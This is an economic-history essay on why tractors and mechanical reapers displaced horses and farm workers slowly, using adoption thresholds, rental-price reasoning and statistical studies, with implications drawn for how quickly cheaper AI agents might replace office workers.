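# Why cheaper machines replaced farm labor slowly, and what that implies for AI agents

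## The slow replacement of horses and farm workers, and the question it raises for AI agents

Between about 1910 and 1960, American farmers replaced their horses and mules with gasoline tractors. Manufacturers had sold tractors since 1902, and by the early 1920s a small one cost a few hundred dollars, but most farms did not have one until the 1950s. Economists treat this as a standard case of slow *diffusion*, the spread of a technology among its possible users and uses over time.

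The case matters again because of *AI agents*, AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks using software tools, with little human direction. An agent told to reconcile a month's invoices, for example, might open the accounting program, match the payments and write to suppliers about the gaps. Agents can do some office tasks for less than a person costs, but farm history gives some reason to doubt that they will soon take over those tasks. How strong that reason is depends on why the tractor took so long to replace horses and farm workers.

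### Fifty years of horses and tractors

White, in an encyclopedia history of the tractor (2008), counts more than 24 million horses and mules on American farms in 1910, or three to four per farm on average. Their number peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell to about 3 million by 1960. Olmstead and Rhode, in *Farms and Farm Structure*, an essay for a standard collection of American historical statistics, count about 1,000 tractors in 1910, 246,000 in 1920 and 920,000 in 1930. The number of tractors passed 4 million in 1953 and then levelled off at around 4.5 million.

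How far along the change was at any date depends on what one counts:

| Year | Farms with a tractor (%) | Farms with horses or mules (%) | Tractors' share of farm horsepower (%) | Farm employment (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6 | about 93 | 10.8 | 13.4 |
| 1930 | 13.5 | 79.9 | 40.0 | 12.5 |
| 1940 | 23.1 | 71.5 | 64.8 | 11.0 |
| 1950 | 46.9 | 54.0 | 87.7 | 9.9 |
| 1959–60 | 72.3 | 30.6 | 96.6 | 7.4 |

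In 1930, fewer than one farm in seven owned a tractor, but tractors supplied 40 percent of the horsepower because large farms bought them first and each one could pull as much as several horses. By 1940, tractors supplied just under 65 percent. More than 70 percent of farms still kept horses or mules that year, including about four in five of those with a tractor.

### Horses are not workers

Tractors, cars and trucks took over the horse's work, and horses had almost no other work to go to. The figures for farm workers, in the last column of the table, are harder to interpret. They were compiled by USDA, the US Department of Agriculture, and show that farm employment fell by only 8 percent, from 13.6 million in 1910 to 12.5 million in 1930, while tractors went from almost nothing to two fifths of the draft power. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, a 2014 economics paper by Manuelli and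 Seshadri, reports that total hours worked on farms hardly changed between 1910 and 1930 and then fell by 76 percent by 1970. The large movement off farms came late, with more than 15 million people leaving the farm sector between 1945 and 1960, as Olmstead and Rhode report. In the worst years of the Depression, between 1931 and 1933, about 750,000 more people moved to farms than left them.

To estimate how much of the fall in farm labor was due to the tractor, Olmstead and Rhode calculated how many more hours American farms would have needed if horses had still pulled the implements. For the years up to 1944, they used the USDA's figures of 940 million hours saved per year in the fields and 760 million in caring for animals. For 1944 to 1959, they had to make an assumption, because new harvesting machines arrived together with better tractors. They credited the tractor with three quarters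 of the hours saved before the harvest and none of those saved during it. Including animal care, this added another 1.7 billion hours. The total of 3.4 billion hours a year equals the work of about 1.74 million people, or roughly 28 percent of the decline in farm employment from 1910 to 1960.

That assumption was cautious. The more generous alternative, which attributes all of the pre-harvest saving and a quarter of the harvest saving to the tractor, gives a share of about 35 percent. Either way, most of the decline had other causes. Nearly half of the saving up to 1944 was time no longer spent on feeding and tending animals, and a farmer who bought a tractor but kept the horses got little of that part of the saving.

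Other machines account for part of the rest. Cars and trucks saved farmers 1.5 billion hours of hauling and travel in 1944, almost as much as tractors did. The number of combines, which cut and thresh grain in one pass, rose from 4,000 in 1920 to 190,000 in 1940. Milking machines had been on sale since 1905, but farmers still milked perhaps 90 percent of cows by hand just before World War II. By the mid-1960s, machines milked nearly every cow in commercial herds.

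Higher wages in town also drew workers off farms. Economists have tried hardest to separate this pull of better jobs from the push of machines in the case of cotton. *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect* (Peterson and Kislev, 1986) used a statistical model of the market for cotton pickers to attribute 79 percent of the decline in hand picking to higher nonfarm wages and 21 percent to cheaper machine harvesting. Grove and Heinicke cite a later split of 60 and 40 percent, but they object to setting pull against push at all. Their objection seems right, because the two causes are hard to separate when a rise in town wages both draws pickers away and gives the farmer who has lost them a reason to buy a picking machine. Even so, many workers left for something better before any machine had taken their place.

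### Why the delay looks puzzling

Tractor prices, adjusted for inflation, fell steeply between 1910 and 1920, and in 1922 Henry Ford cut the price of his small Fordson from $625 to $395. Manuelli and Seshadri point out that real tractor prices in the 1940s and 1950s were about the same as in the 1920s. Price alone therefore doesn't explain how fast farmers adopted tractors, because the share of farms with one rose by 6 percentage points between 1925 and 1930 but by nearly 13 points between 1945 and 1950.

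Tractors spread slowly for several possible reasons, and economists still disagree about how much each one mattered. A list on the economics blog Conversable Economist includes slow learning, farms too small for a tractor, lack of money, and later improvements to the tractor itself.

Researchers often measure how fast a technology spreads by its *10-90 lag*, the number of years it takes to go from 10 percent to 90 percent of its eventual use. To judge whether fifty years is unusual, we can compare it with the lags Manuelli and Seshadri collected. One study of 21 innovations found a lag of 15 years, and another of 265 innovations found that most lags fell between 15 and 30 years. Diesel locomotives took 25 years and steam locomotives 54, while hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed, took only 4 to 12.

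The farm census gives a rough estimate of the tractor's 10-90 lag, the time it took to go from a tenth to nine tenths of its highest level of adoption. If that level is the 81 percent of farms that had a tractor in 1969, tractors passed a tenth of it in about 1925 and nine tenths in about 1959, a lag of about 34 years. Their share of horsepower gives almost the same result. Adoption was therefore slow, but not extremely so. The familiar "half century" is longer partly because it includes the more than twenty years before tractors reached a tenth of their market, which the 10-90 lag leaves out.

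Hybrid corn is an exception. Many of the farmers who hesitated over tractors switched seed within a few years, so general conservatism can't explain both. A more likely explanation is that the new seed was much easier to adopt than a tractor. It went into the same field and did the whole job of the old seed, and a farmer could try a little of it for one season.

### What "cheaper" has to include

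*Cost parity* is the point at which running a machine or AI agent on a task costs no more than paying a person to do it. For plowing, a farmer reached it when an acre cost no more to plow with a tractor than with a hired man and a team of horses. Whether a machine has reached parity depends on which costs are counted. *Full cost* means everything a user pays to get usable work from a machine, including the purchase or running price, installation, checking, repair, upkeep and the losses from its errors. An early tractor without a good air filter could need its valves reworked within a year, so its full cost included that repair as well as fuel.

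AI models can look far cheaper than human experts when only the cost of running them is counted. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from real work in 44 occupations, with tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. OpenAI reported that its models did such tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than the experts. But those figures cover only the models' running time and the price of using them, and leave out "human oversight, iteration, and integration", according to the company's statement in Constellation Research's *Why CxOs, enterprises need to follow OpenAI's GDPval LLM benchmark*. *GDPval* therefore also examines cases in which an expert reviews the model's output, asks again if it is poor, and does the task personally if the model produces nothing satisfactory. It still finds possible savings after including the cost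 of the expert's time.

Suppose that a task takes seven hours to do by hand, that checking a model's version takes one hour, and that half of those versions are unusable and have to be redone. The average task then takes one hour of checking plus 3.5 hours of redoing, or 4.5 hours in total. The saving is about a third, compared with 99 percent if we count only the price of running the model. These made-up numbers are not far from the test, in which graders needed more than an hour for each comparison and the best model matched or beat the human expert on 47.6 percent of tasks. (Losing to an expert doesn't make a piece of work unusable, so the example may be too harsh.) Models have become much better since 2025, which reduces the redoing, but the hour of checking remains until someone is willing to skip it.

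The *reliability threshold* is the success rate above which a machine's output is worth using without a person redoing or fully checking it. A bookkeeper no longer needs to read every invoice an AI agent files once the agent's mistakes cost less than the reading. The threshold is higher for preparing tax returns than for filing receipts, because mistakes on a tax return are more expensive.

Even a reliable machine may do only part of a job. The employer must then keep the old worker or animal for the *residual tasks*, the parts the machine cannot do. According to White, plowing took the most power on the farm, about 60 percent of the year's total for wheat, and many farmers kept one or two extra horses just for that. The first tractors plowed very well, but their steel wheels, weight and low clearance made them useless for weeding between rows of growing corn or cotton. So a tractor could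 replace a corn farmer's extra horses, but the farmer still had to keep and feed the rest of the team.

The last term is *complementary investment*, the spending on equipment, skills, data and reorganization that a new machine needs before it becomes much use. After 1922 tractors came with a power take-off, a turning shaft that could drive an implement directly from the engine. Implement makers had to redesign their equipment to use the shaft, and farmers had to buy the new versions. An office that adopts AI agents may likewise have to organize its records and decide who is responsible for an agent's mistakes.

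### The inference in question

The claim examined here is that once AI is cheaper than a worker, the worker is soon replaced. *Replacement* means using a machine to do a person's work, rather than to help the person do it.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models an organization that gives each task to whichever person or AI agent has the lowest cost after adjusting for risk. For AI, the risks include unreliable output, legal compliance and damage to reputation, so comparing wages with the price of an AI service is not enough. Without further constraints, the cheapest candidate gets the entire task. If AI keeps getting cheaper while human costs stay the same, a task that has passed to AI never has to return to a person. This last result assumes that switching costs almost nothing, but switching was expensive for a farmer with a barn full of horse-drawn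 implements. The paper describes what an organization would prefer under given conditions. It makes no forecasts, and its model doesn't imply that AI will replace people soon.

Human Progress, a website on long-run trends, draws the opposite conclusion from the tractor. It quotes *The Economist*'s remark of December 2023 that the tractor "conquered the world with a whimper, not a bang", and infers that many middle-class professions are probably safe from automation for a while longer. That inference is also too quick, because factories had to build tractors one at a time and farmers had to find the money for them, whereas an office can rent an AI agent by the task and get an improved one without buying anything new. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) notes that computers and communications technology raised productivity much faster than steam had, and suggests that the effects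 of AI may arrive faster than those of earlier technologies of this kind.

What the delay implies depends on whether tractors in the 1920s saved most farms money once every cost was counted. If they didn't, farmers were right to wait, and the delay is no evidence that people leave a cheaper machine unused. It would show only that the purchase price was a poor measure of what a tractor cost. If tractors did save money and farmers still held back, the case against expecting cheaper machines to replace workers soon is much stronger. Statistical studies of tractor adoption bear directly on this question, as do natural experiments in which a law or another outside event suddenly made farm workers scarce and researchers could see whether farmers turned to machines.

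Histories of electric factories and automatic telephone exchanges, and studies of computers in firms, are evidence of how long complementary investment takes once a machine works. The useful evidence for AI agents is more direct. It includes the cost of replacing a given piece of human work, how often agents succeed in controlled tests, and what has happened to jobs in workplaces that already use them. Estimating a number of years from any of this evidence requires a model in which full cost, reliability and the tasks left to people can change at different rates.

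## Models of when a machine is worth buying

Whether a machine saves a farmer money depends partly on how much work the farmer has for it. An 1851 estimate of the value of the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain, left this out. By that estimate, a reaper did the work of 12 men at $1.50 a day, so it was worth $18 a day and paid back its price in just over five days. But a reaper cut eight to fifteen acres a day, and *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, a student paper on early reaper sales, points out that most farmers did not grow enough wheat to keep one busy for five days.

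### The break-even acreage

Obed Hussey patented a reaper in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick patented another in 1834, but American farmers bought few of them until the mid-1850s. In 1966 the economist Paul David proposed that farmers waited mainly because most American farms had been too small for a reaper to pay, as Rhodes (2016) summarizes in *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*. Historians had previously attributed the eventual rush to high wheat prices during the Crimean War.

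David's argument rests on an *adoption threshold*, the scale of operation above which a machine with a fixed cost is cheaper than the labor it saves. A reaper costs its owner roughly the same amount each year, *c*, whether it cuts ten acres or fifty. On every acre it saves *L* days of work, and each day would have cost the farmer a wage of *w*. On a farm with *x* acres of grain the yearly saving is therefore *L* × *w* × *x*, and it just covers the cost of the machine when *x* equals

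*S* = *c* / (*L* × *w*).

David calculated the yearly cost as *c* = (*d* + 0.5*r*) × *C*, where *C* is the purchase price, *d* the fraction of the machine that wears out each year and *r* the interest rate. The formula halves the interest because a machine that wears out evenly ties up, on average, about half its price over its life.

Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, applied David's method to Ontario, and the Ontario figures illustrate the calculation. A man with a cradle, a scythe fitted with a frame to catch the stalks, cut about two acres a day. An early reaper with a crew of two cut about twelve. Twelve acres took six days of labor by hand and two by machine, so the reaper saved a third of a day per acre, or 42 cents at the 1850 wage of $1.25. A Canadian-made reaper cost up to $130 and lasted perhaps ten years. Assuming 6 percent interest,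 owning one cost 13 percent of its price, or $16.90 a year. The labor savings covered that cost at a threshold of about 41 acres of grain.

David's own threshold for the Midwest in the early 1850s was similar, at about 46 acres, according to the Shenandoah paper. That was 21 acres more than the average farm there had in grain. Over the next four years the gap shrank to 5 acres, partly because farms grew but mainly because railroad building and other work raised wages relative to the price of a reaper. On this account, farmers bought reapers at about the time they became profitable, so they were not slow to adopt them.

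### The dispute over the reaper

The threshold is sensitive to the machine's lifespan and the interest rate, neither of which was recorded well. Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, cites an Illinois farm committee of the 1850s that expected a reaper to last only five years, and a manufacturer whose credit terms in 1860 implied interest of 29 percent. In the Ontario example, a five-year life and interest of 10 percent would raise the yearly cost from 13 to 25 percent of the price, and the threshold from 41 to 78 acres.

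Olmstead's revisions had a similar effect on David's threshold, which Olmstead said more than doubled. In a 1977 comment defending the threshold model, Lewis Jones recalculated the increase as 93 percent. Olmstead accepted the correction in *The Diffusion of the Reaper* (1979) but called this point the least important of his three objections. The correction does not rescue David's explanation. If the threshold was nearly 90 acres and the average farm had about 25 acres in grain, very few farms should have bought a reaper, yet McCormick's company alone sold more than 5,000 in 1859.

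Sharing machines is one way around this difficulty. Olmstead found in random samples of McCormick's sales ledgers that two or more people bought the reaper together in 24 percent of sales in 1854 and 23 percent in 1859. Other farmers paid for *custom work*, in which a machine's owner does jobs for others so that small users need not buy their own. One satisfied customer in an 1861 catalog had used his machine on his own land and some fifteen other farms.

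Farm size matters much less to a farmer who can hire a reaper. The Shenandoah paper puts the price of hiring one in the Midwest in 1852 at 50 to 75 cents an acre. If that included the crew, the farmer saved the full half day of cradling per acre, worth 75 cents at a wage of $1.50 a day. Hiring then paid as well per acre on five acres as on fifty, if the reaper's owner would come for such a small job.

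Pomfret found no record of farmers sharing or renting reapers in Ontario before 1870, and suggests several reasons why they might not have. The early machines weighed over half a ton, the harvest lasted two weeks at most, and the second farmer to use the reaper would have had overripe grain that shattered when cut. Pomfret admits that two farmers could have taken turns going first, and calls his case against sharing far from proven. Canadian makers also left no sales records as accessible as McCormick's, so the lack of recorded sharing is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

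Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, gave stronger evidence that farmers in the United States shared reapers. They analyzed a large body of new data on early buyers and found a surprisingly large number of small farmers among them. They also found that local markets and cooperative exchanges for reaping had developed and helped the machine spread faster. They therefore doubt the usefulness of a threshold calculated for each farm separately. A reaper still had to cut enough acres to pay back its fixed cost, but those acres could belong to several farms. How soon a small farmer could use a reaper therefore depended on how easily neighbors could arrange to share one.

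Olmstead's second objection was that David treated the reaper of the 1830s as a finished product. McCormick sold two reapers in 1840 and later admitted they were not very useful. Early reapers also needed a man to rake the cut grain off the machine. Self-raking models did not, and by 1864 they made up two thirds of McCormick's output. In the Ontario example, cutting the crew from two to one raises the saving from 42 to 52 cents an acre and lowers the threshold from 41 acres to 32 if the price stays the same. Pomfret otherwise defends the threshold model but agrees with Olmstead here, and ranks better design as the most important cause of the reaper's spread in Ontario, ahead of farm size and wages.

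The third objection is that large acreages may have been a result of the reaper as well as a reason to buy one, because a farmer who knew that a machine would get the harvest in could sow more grain. Pomfret tested how much this could matter in Ontario, where the area under grain nearly tripled between 1850 and 1870. By his rough estimate, the reaper lowered the cost of harvesting wheat by 2.5 cents a bushel, while the price of wheat in Toronto rose by more than a dollar. The reaper can therefore explain only a small part of the expansion in Ontario, though it may have mattered more where wheat prices rose less.

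### What it costs to own a machine for a year

David's formula for the yearly cost counts interest and wear, but a machine also loses value when a better one comes out. Economists include this loss in the *rental price*, which is what it costs to use a durable machine for one year, counting interest, wear and its loss of resale value. In the notation of Manuelli and Seshadri, the rental price is

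*q* = *p*(now) − (1 − *δ*) × *p*(next year) / (1 + *r*).

Here *p* is the price of a new machine of a given quality, *δ* is the share of the machine that wears out in a year and *r* is again the interest rate. The formula describes a farmer who buys a machine, uses it for a year and sells what is left of it. The farmer gets the resale money a year after paying for the machine, so the formula discounts it at the interest rate. The formula does not include the cost of fuel and repairs.

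A farmer buys a tractor for $1,000. It loses a tenth of its usefulness each year, and the interest rate is 6 percent. If tractor prices stay the same, the farmer can sell it after a year for $900, which is worth $849 today, so the year's use costs $151. If everyone instead expects an equally good new tractor to cost 10 percent less next year, the farmer can expect to sell the used one for only $810, which is worth $764 today, so the year's use costs $236. The expected price drop raises the cost of owning the tractor this year by more than half, even though the tractor and its purchase price are the same.

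An improved model has the same effect as a price cut. If next year's tractor still costs $1,000 but does a ninth more work than this year's, nobody will then pay more than $810 for a used tractor from this year that does a tenth less work than it did when new.

This is why waiting can be rational even when a machine already works well. A farmer who would save $200 a year with the tractor should buy it if prices are steady, since a year's use costs $151. If the farmer expects the 10 percent fall, the year's use costs $236, and it is better to keep the horses for another year. If prices then settle at $900, the yearly cost drops to $136 and the farmer should buy. The delay in this example comes entirely from progress in making tractors. Manuelli and Seshadri find that quality-adjusted tractor prices stopped falling steeply in the mid-1920s, so farmers had the most reason to wait before then.

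By the same reasoning, David's reaper thresholds are too low for a time when designs were improving quickly. The size of the error depends on what farmers expected, which no census recorded.

### When the farmer already owns the old equipment

A grain cradle cost little, so a farmer who replaced it with a reaper had almost no old equipment to write off, whereas a farmer who switched to a tractor usually already owned horses. The economist W. E. G. Salter, whom Pomfret quotes, blames slow technical progress on existing equipment, which "inhibits immediate adjustment to a flow of new techniques".

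Under Salter's rule, a farmer keeps using old equipment as long as its running cost is below the full cost of new equipment, including the purchase price. The purchase price of the old equipment doesn't count because the farmer has already paid it and can't get the money back.

Suppose plowing an acre with horses costs $2.00 for feed, care and a driver, plus 80 cents for interest and wear on the team. A tractor costs $1.20 an acre to run and another $1.20 to own. A farmer who owns neither compares $2.80 with $2.40 and buys the tractor. A neighbor who already owns a healthy team compares $2.00 with $2.40 and keeps the horses. Both are right, so horses and tractors would work side by side on otherwise identical farms. The neighbor switches when the team wears out, or earlier if the tractor's full cost falls below $2.00 or if more expensive feed or labor pushes the horses' running cost above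 $2.40.

Horses complicate the rule because a farmer could sell them. By keeping a team, the farmer gives up the money it would sell for, and a share of that belongs in the running cost. But when many farmers sell at once, the price of horses falls, and keeping them becomes cheaper for everyone else. A mature farm horse also needed about three acres of cropland for its feed, according to *Reshaping the Landscape*, a study of the tractor's effects on American farming. As horses disappeared, that land could grow other things, and feed for the remaining horses was likely to get cheaper. So as more farmers gave up horses, the tractor had to compete with a cheaper alternative on the farms that still used them.

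Salter's rule still can't account for the whole delay. If horses work for fifteen years and their ages are evenly spread, a fifteenth retire each year. Even if farmers kept every horse until it retired and then replaced it with a tractor, the switch would go from 10 to 90 percent complete in 12 years, about a third of the tractor's actual lag. Farmers also kept investing in horses while the total number fell, as Manuelli and Seshadri note. The rule explains why people keep equipment they have, but not why they buy more of it. Some of those buyers must still have found a new horse cheaper than a tractor, or been unable to get a tractor.

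### Why a steady fall in cost produces an S-shaped curve

The number of users of a new technology typically grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, which gives an S-shaped curve on a graph. Differences among users are enough to produce this shape. Imagine a region where farms average 50 acres of grain and about two thirds of them have between 35 and 65. The sizes follow the usual bell curve, with many farms near the middle and few at either end. Let the threshold for buying a reaper fall by a steady 2 acres a year, and let every farmer buy as soon as it pays:

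| Year | Threshold (acres) | Farms with a reaper (%) | Increase over five years (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 80 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 70 | 9 | 7 |
| 15 | 60 | 25 | 16 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 25 | 40 | 75 | 25 |
| 30 | 30 | 91 | 16 |
| 35 | 20 | 98 | 7 |
| 40 | 10 | 100 | 2 |

The threshold *S* falls by the same amount every year, but it passes few farms at the top of the size range, many in the middle and few at the bottom. The share of farms with a reaper is the area under the size distribution *f*(*x*) to the right of *S*, and it grows each year by *f*(*S*) times the fall in *S*.

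The 10-90 lag in this region is 19 years, even though every farm buys a machine as soon as the threshold falls below its size. The lag is the time the threshold takes to fall from a size that only a tenth of farms exceed to a size that nine tenths exceed. If the first size is five times the second, the threshold has to fall by four fifths, which takes about 31 years at 5 percent a year and about 15 years at 10 percent. A long lag can therefore mean that users differ a great deal, that costs are falling slowly, or both.

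David compared the threshold only with the average farm size, which doesn't show how many farms were above the threshold. Pomfret used the whole distribution of farm sizes in the censuses, and his estimates followed the actual spread of reapers in Ontario. He then changed one cause at a time, estimating, for instance, how many reapers Ontario would have had in 1870 if farm sizes had stayed as they were in 1860. The effect of each cause depended on the others. A rise in wages hardly mattered while the threshold was far above the size of most farms, but it could add many buyers once the threshold had fallen to the sizes where most farms were concentrated.

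### What the models leave out

Calculations like these can show that a delay needs no special explanation, because the machine was not yet profitable for most users, and which change in cost would have shortened the delay most. But a good fit to an S-shaped curve is weak evidence for any one model. Manuelli and Seshadri reproduce the tractor's adoption curve without a threshold, by assuming that farmers could rent exactly as much tractor time as they wanted while wages and tractor quality changed. Models in which farmers learn from one another can produce the same shape.

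The threshold model also assumes that a farmer who would gain from a machine can pay for it. Olmstead, in *The Civil War as a Catalyst of Technological Change in Agriculture*, observes that farmers have usually bought machines in good years, when they had cash, and put off buying in bad ones. He adds that it took both a reaper and horses to pull it to replace harvest workers. The northern states had 8 percent fewer horses and mules at the end of the Civil War than in 1860, so a reaper could be a poor purchase during the war even when labor was scarce. Pomfret also left out repairs because he had no data on breakdowns, which makes his thresholds somewhat too low.

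Another assumption is that every day of labor saved is worth a day's wage. That was true for a farmer who hired harvest hands and could now hire fewer. A farmer who couldn't find enough hands gained more than the wage, because grain left standing too long was lost. But a family that cut its own grain had no wages to save. The reaper gave it some free days in July, which could cover the machine's price only if the family had other useful work or could find paid work nearby.

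## Statistical studies of the American tractor, 1910 to 1960

Price records, farm censuses and surveys from the time give some idea of whether the farmers who kept their horses in the 1920s were right to. Manuelli and Seshadri note that earlier researchers commonly found that farmers had adopted the tractor too slowly. The historian Sally Clarke, for example, argues that many farmers in the Corn Belt, the corn-growing states around Iowa and Illinois, went without a tractor that would have saved them money. Manuelli and Seshadri conclude instead that farmers switched about as fast as it paid them to, and other later researchers point to tasks that early tractors could not do.

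### A model in which nothing holds farmers back

Manuelli and Seshadri modeled how quickly farmers would have switched to tractors if they had faced no obstacles. Farmers in the model can rent tractors, horses and land in any amount, so they need neither a large farm nor a loan. Each year they choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses and labor. The model uses actual prices, wages, interest rates and running costs from 1910 to 1960, averaged over five years partly to allow for the time real farmers need to adjust.

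In this model, a rise in wages makes horses more expensive relative to tractors, because horses need more labor for the same work. Real farm wages hardly changed in the first two decades, halved in the early 1930s, and doubled between 1940 and 1950.

Tractor prices were harder to compare over time because a tractor built in 1950 was a much better machine than one built in 1920. Manuelli and Seshadri had data on the prices, sales and features of almost every model sold between 1919 and 1955. They compared models sold in the same year to estimate how much each feature added to the price, then used those estimates to work out how much of the change in prices over time was due to better tractors. They found that the quality of the average tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while the cost of a given amount of quality fell by about a third. Because these changes largely offset each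 other, the price of a typical tractor rose only modestly.

In Manuelli and Seshadri's model, the number of tractors closely follows the real number, from the slow start to the surge after 1940. They conclude that farmers adopted tractors about as fast as they would have in perfect markets.

The model fits the data partly because Manuelli and Seshadri chose its parameters to match the actual stocks of tractors and horses, relative to farm output, in 1910 and 1960. They also used the actual mix of tractors and horses over the years to estimate how readily farmers would swap one for the other. Farm employment and land prices are a better test because the model was not fitted to them. Its figures have a correlation of 0.73 with actual farm employment and 0.67 with actual land prices. The model does worse on horses, which disappear much faster after 1940 than they did on real farms.

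To find out what drove adoption, Manuelli and Seshadri reran the model, removing one cause at a time. With wages held at their 1910 level, it predicts about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality held at its 1910 level, it predicts far too few in every decade, and the gap is widest after 1940.

Stokey (2021), in *Technology diffusion*, a review of research on how producers adopt new methods, explains the same results by rising wages. The steepest fall in tractor prices came before 1920 and did not lead many farmers to buy, whereas the rapid adoption of the late 1930s and 1940s came as wages rose. Stokey also notes that the estimated quality of tractors rose only a little between 1935 and 1940 and then barely changed until 1948. Better tractors therefore can't explain why so many farmers bought one in the 1940s in particular. But the experiment with quality removes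 every improvement since 1910, without which a tractor would have been worth much less to a farmer paying 1950 wages. On these estimates, earlier improvements made the tractor a good buy at high wages, and the rise in wages determined when most farmers bought one.

Other models can produce a similar curve. Stokey describes one by Chen in which farmers pay a fixed cost to switch to modern equipment. The most able farmers, who also run the largest farms, switch first, and others follow as equipment gets cheaper. Larger farms in the United States did adopt tractors first. Manuelli and Seshadri's model can't predict this because it treats all of American agriculture as one farm.

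### How much farm size and prices mattered

In *Reshaping the Landscape*, Olmstead and Rhode compared 48 states at eight dates between 1920 and 1959. Their main difficulty was that causation ran both ways, since large farms had more reason to buy tractors and farmers who bought tractors took on more land. In a 1916 survey in Illinois, about a third of the owners who considered their tractor profitable had added land, 120 acres on average. In the Dakotas, 44 percent of tractor buyers had added land, 139 acres on average.

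To separate the two effects, Olmstead and Rhode estimated one equation for tractor ownership and another for farm size. This method works only if each equation includes a variable that has no direct effect on the other outcome. They assumed that the costs of tractors and gasoline, relative to wages, affected farm size only by changing how many farmers bought tractors. They also assumed that the cost of land relative to wages and the date each state was settled affected tractor ownership only by changing farm size. They found that each outcome affected the other, but that farm size had the larger effect. Ten percent more cropland per farm raised the odds of owning a tractor by about 8 percent, and a 10 percent rise in those odds raised cropland per farm by about 2.4 percent.

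The odds here are the number of farms with a tractor divided by the number without. In 1920 there was one farm with a tractor for every 27 without, and in 1959 there were 2.6 with a tractor for every one without, so the odds rose about 70-fold. Olmstead and Rhode measured this rise in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition and so allow each cause to have a percentage share:

| Cause | Share of the rise in the log odds (%) | Factor by which it multiplied the odds |
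|---|---|---|
| Larger farms | 8 | 1.4 |
| Cheaper tractors and fuel relative to wages | 22 | 2.6 |
| Everything else | 70 | about 20 |

The last row is mostly changes that affected all states at the same time. These probably include better tractors and the spread of information about them, but the equation can't separate their effects.

The 22 percent is a rough figure, because neither tractor costs nor fuel prices separately have an effect clearly different from zero in that equation. It also includes the effect of tractors lasting longer. Olmstead and Rhode assumed that a tractor lost 13.3 percent of its value a year in 1925 but only 5.6 percent in 1960, which lowers the yearly cost in their figures.

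The 22 percent share for prices agrees well with the frictionless model. If tractor and fuel costs had stayed at their 1920 level relative to wages, the equation implies that about 51 percent of farms would have had a tractor in 1959, instead of 72 percent. That is 30 percent fewer, about the same reduction Manuelli and Seshadri found when they held wages fixed. The equation also implies that about 12 percent of farms would have had one if only farm sizes and prices had changed. (These are rough calculations from national averages, and Manuelli and Seshadri counted tractors, not farms with tractors.) Prices and farm size therefore explain less than half of the change under both approaches.

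Farm size may have mattered so little partly because farmers could hire someone else's tractor. In the western United States and Canada between 1905 and 1909, such custom work accounted for about 44 percent of plowing by gasoline tractors. In surveys from 1915 to 1922, at least 40 percent of tractors did some work for hire, and owners with small farms were the most likely to offer it because they had the most idle time. By 1940, about a quarter of farms had neither a tractor nor a draft animal, a larger share than in the 1920s. Many of these farms probably hired contractors, so the percentage of farms that owned a tractor understates the percentage that used one.

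Manuelli and Seshadri assume that farmers could rent tractors freely, and they cite custom work as evidence. Custom work supports the assumption only in part, because neighbors tend to need their plowing done in the same few weeks. Olmstead and Rhode found that many farmers valued owning a tractor because they could do the work on time without depending on hired help.

### Corn farms that still needed their horses

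Tractors became useful for more kinds of work, which explains much of what the state comparison does not. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross 2017) cites a 1922 engineering article that found the common tractor could do 77 percent of field operations in growing grain but only 38 percent in row crops such as corn, where farmers still needed horses to weed between the rows.

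A tractor that did 38 percent of the work replaced a smaller share of the horses. According to the same article, a corn farm needed four to six horses for the jobs the tractor couldn't do, and five or six horses could do all the farm's work without a tractor. The article concluded that on such a farm "the investment in a tractor is not justifiable on the basis of economy".

Suppose a horse costs $100 a year to keep and a tractor costs $250 a year to own and run. A wheat farm with six horses buys a tractor and keeps two horses for the remaining jobs. It saves $400 on horses, so it is $150 a year better off. A corn farm with six horses buys the same tractor but has to keep five horses because it needs them to weed the corn in June. It saves only $100 on horses, so it is $150 a year worse off. The tractor also saves some of the driver's time on both farms, but on the corn farm that time would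 have to be worth more than $150 a year for the tractor to pay for itself.

Because weeding was still left to horses, the corn farmer had to keep enough of them for the busiest weeks of weeding, and they could also do the plowing at little extra cost. The tractor therefore had to compete with horses whose keep he was already paying for.

Tractor makers knew about this problem by the end of the 1910s but were slow to solve it. International Harvester, a large maker of farm equipment, began work on an all-purpose tractor around 1919. In 1921 its executives voted to stop funding the project, which survived only because the company's president had set money aside. The project produced the Farmall, which went on general sale in 1925. It stood high enough to pass over growing corn, and its wheels could be moved to fit the rows. Ford, which then dominated the market, had no such project. Other makers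 copied the Farmall, and general-purpose models rose to 38 percent of tractor sales in 1935 and 85 percent in 1940.

If weeding was what held corn farmers back, tractors should have spread first where farmers grew wheat, and reached corn country only after the Farmall. Gross tested this with census figures for about a thousand counties in twelve Midwestern states. For each period, the table shows how much faster the share of farms with a tractor grew in counties that had an extra 10 percent of their farmland in wheat or in corn in 1925:

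| Period | Extra growth per 10% of farmland in wheat (percentage points) | Extra growth per 10% of farmland in corn (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1925–1930 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| 1930–1940 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| 1925–1940 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

Wheat counties moved ahead in tractor adoption in the late 1920s, and corn counties caught up completely in the 1930s. This pattern remains after Gross adjusts for farm size, the use of horses and hired labor, mortgage debt, interest rates, climate and distance from dealers.

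The ages of the tractors fit this explanation too. The 1940 census asked farmers when their newest tractor was made. In corn counties, it was much more likely than elsewhere to date from after 1935 and much less likely to date from before 1930. Corn farmers do not seem to have bought tractors in the 1930s mainly to pull the new mechanical corn pickers, because by 1940 only about 10 percent of farms in Iowa had a picker, while 55 percent had a tractor.

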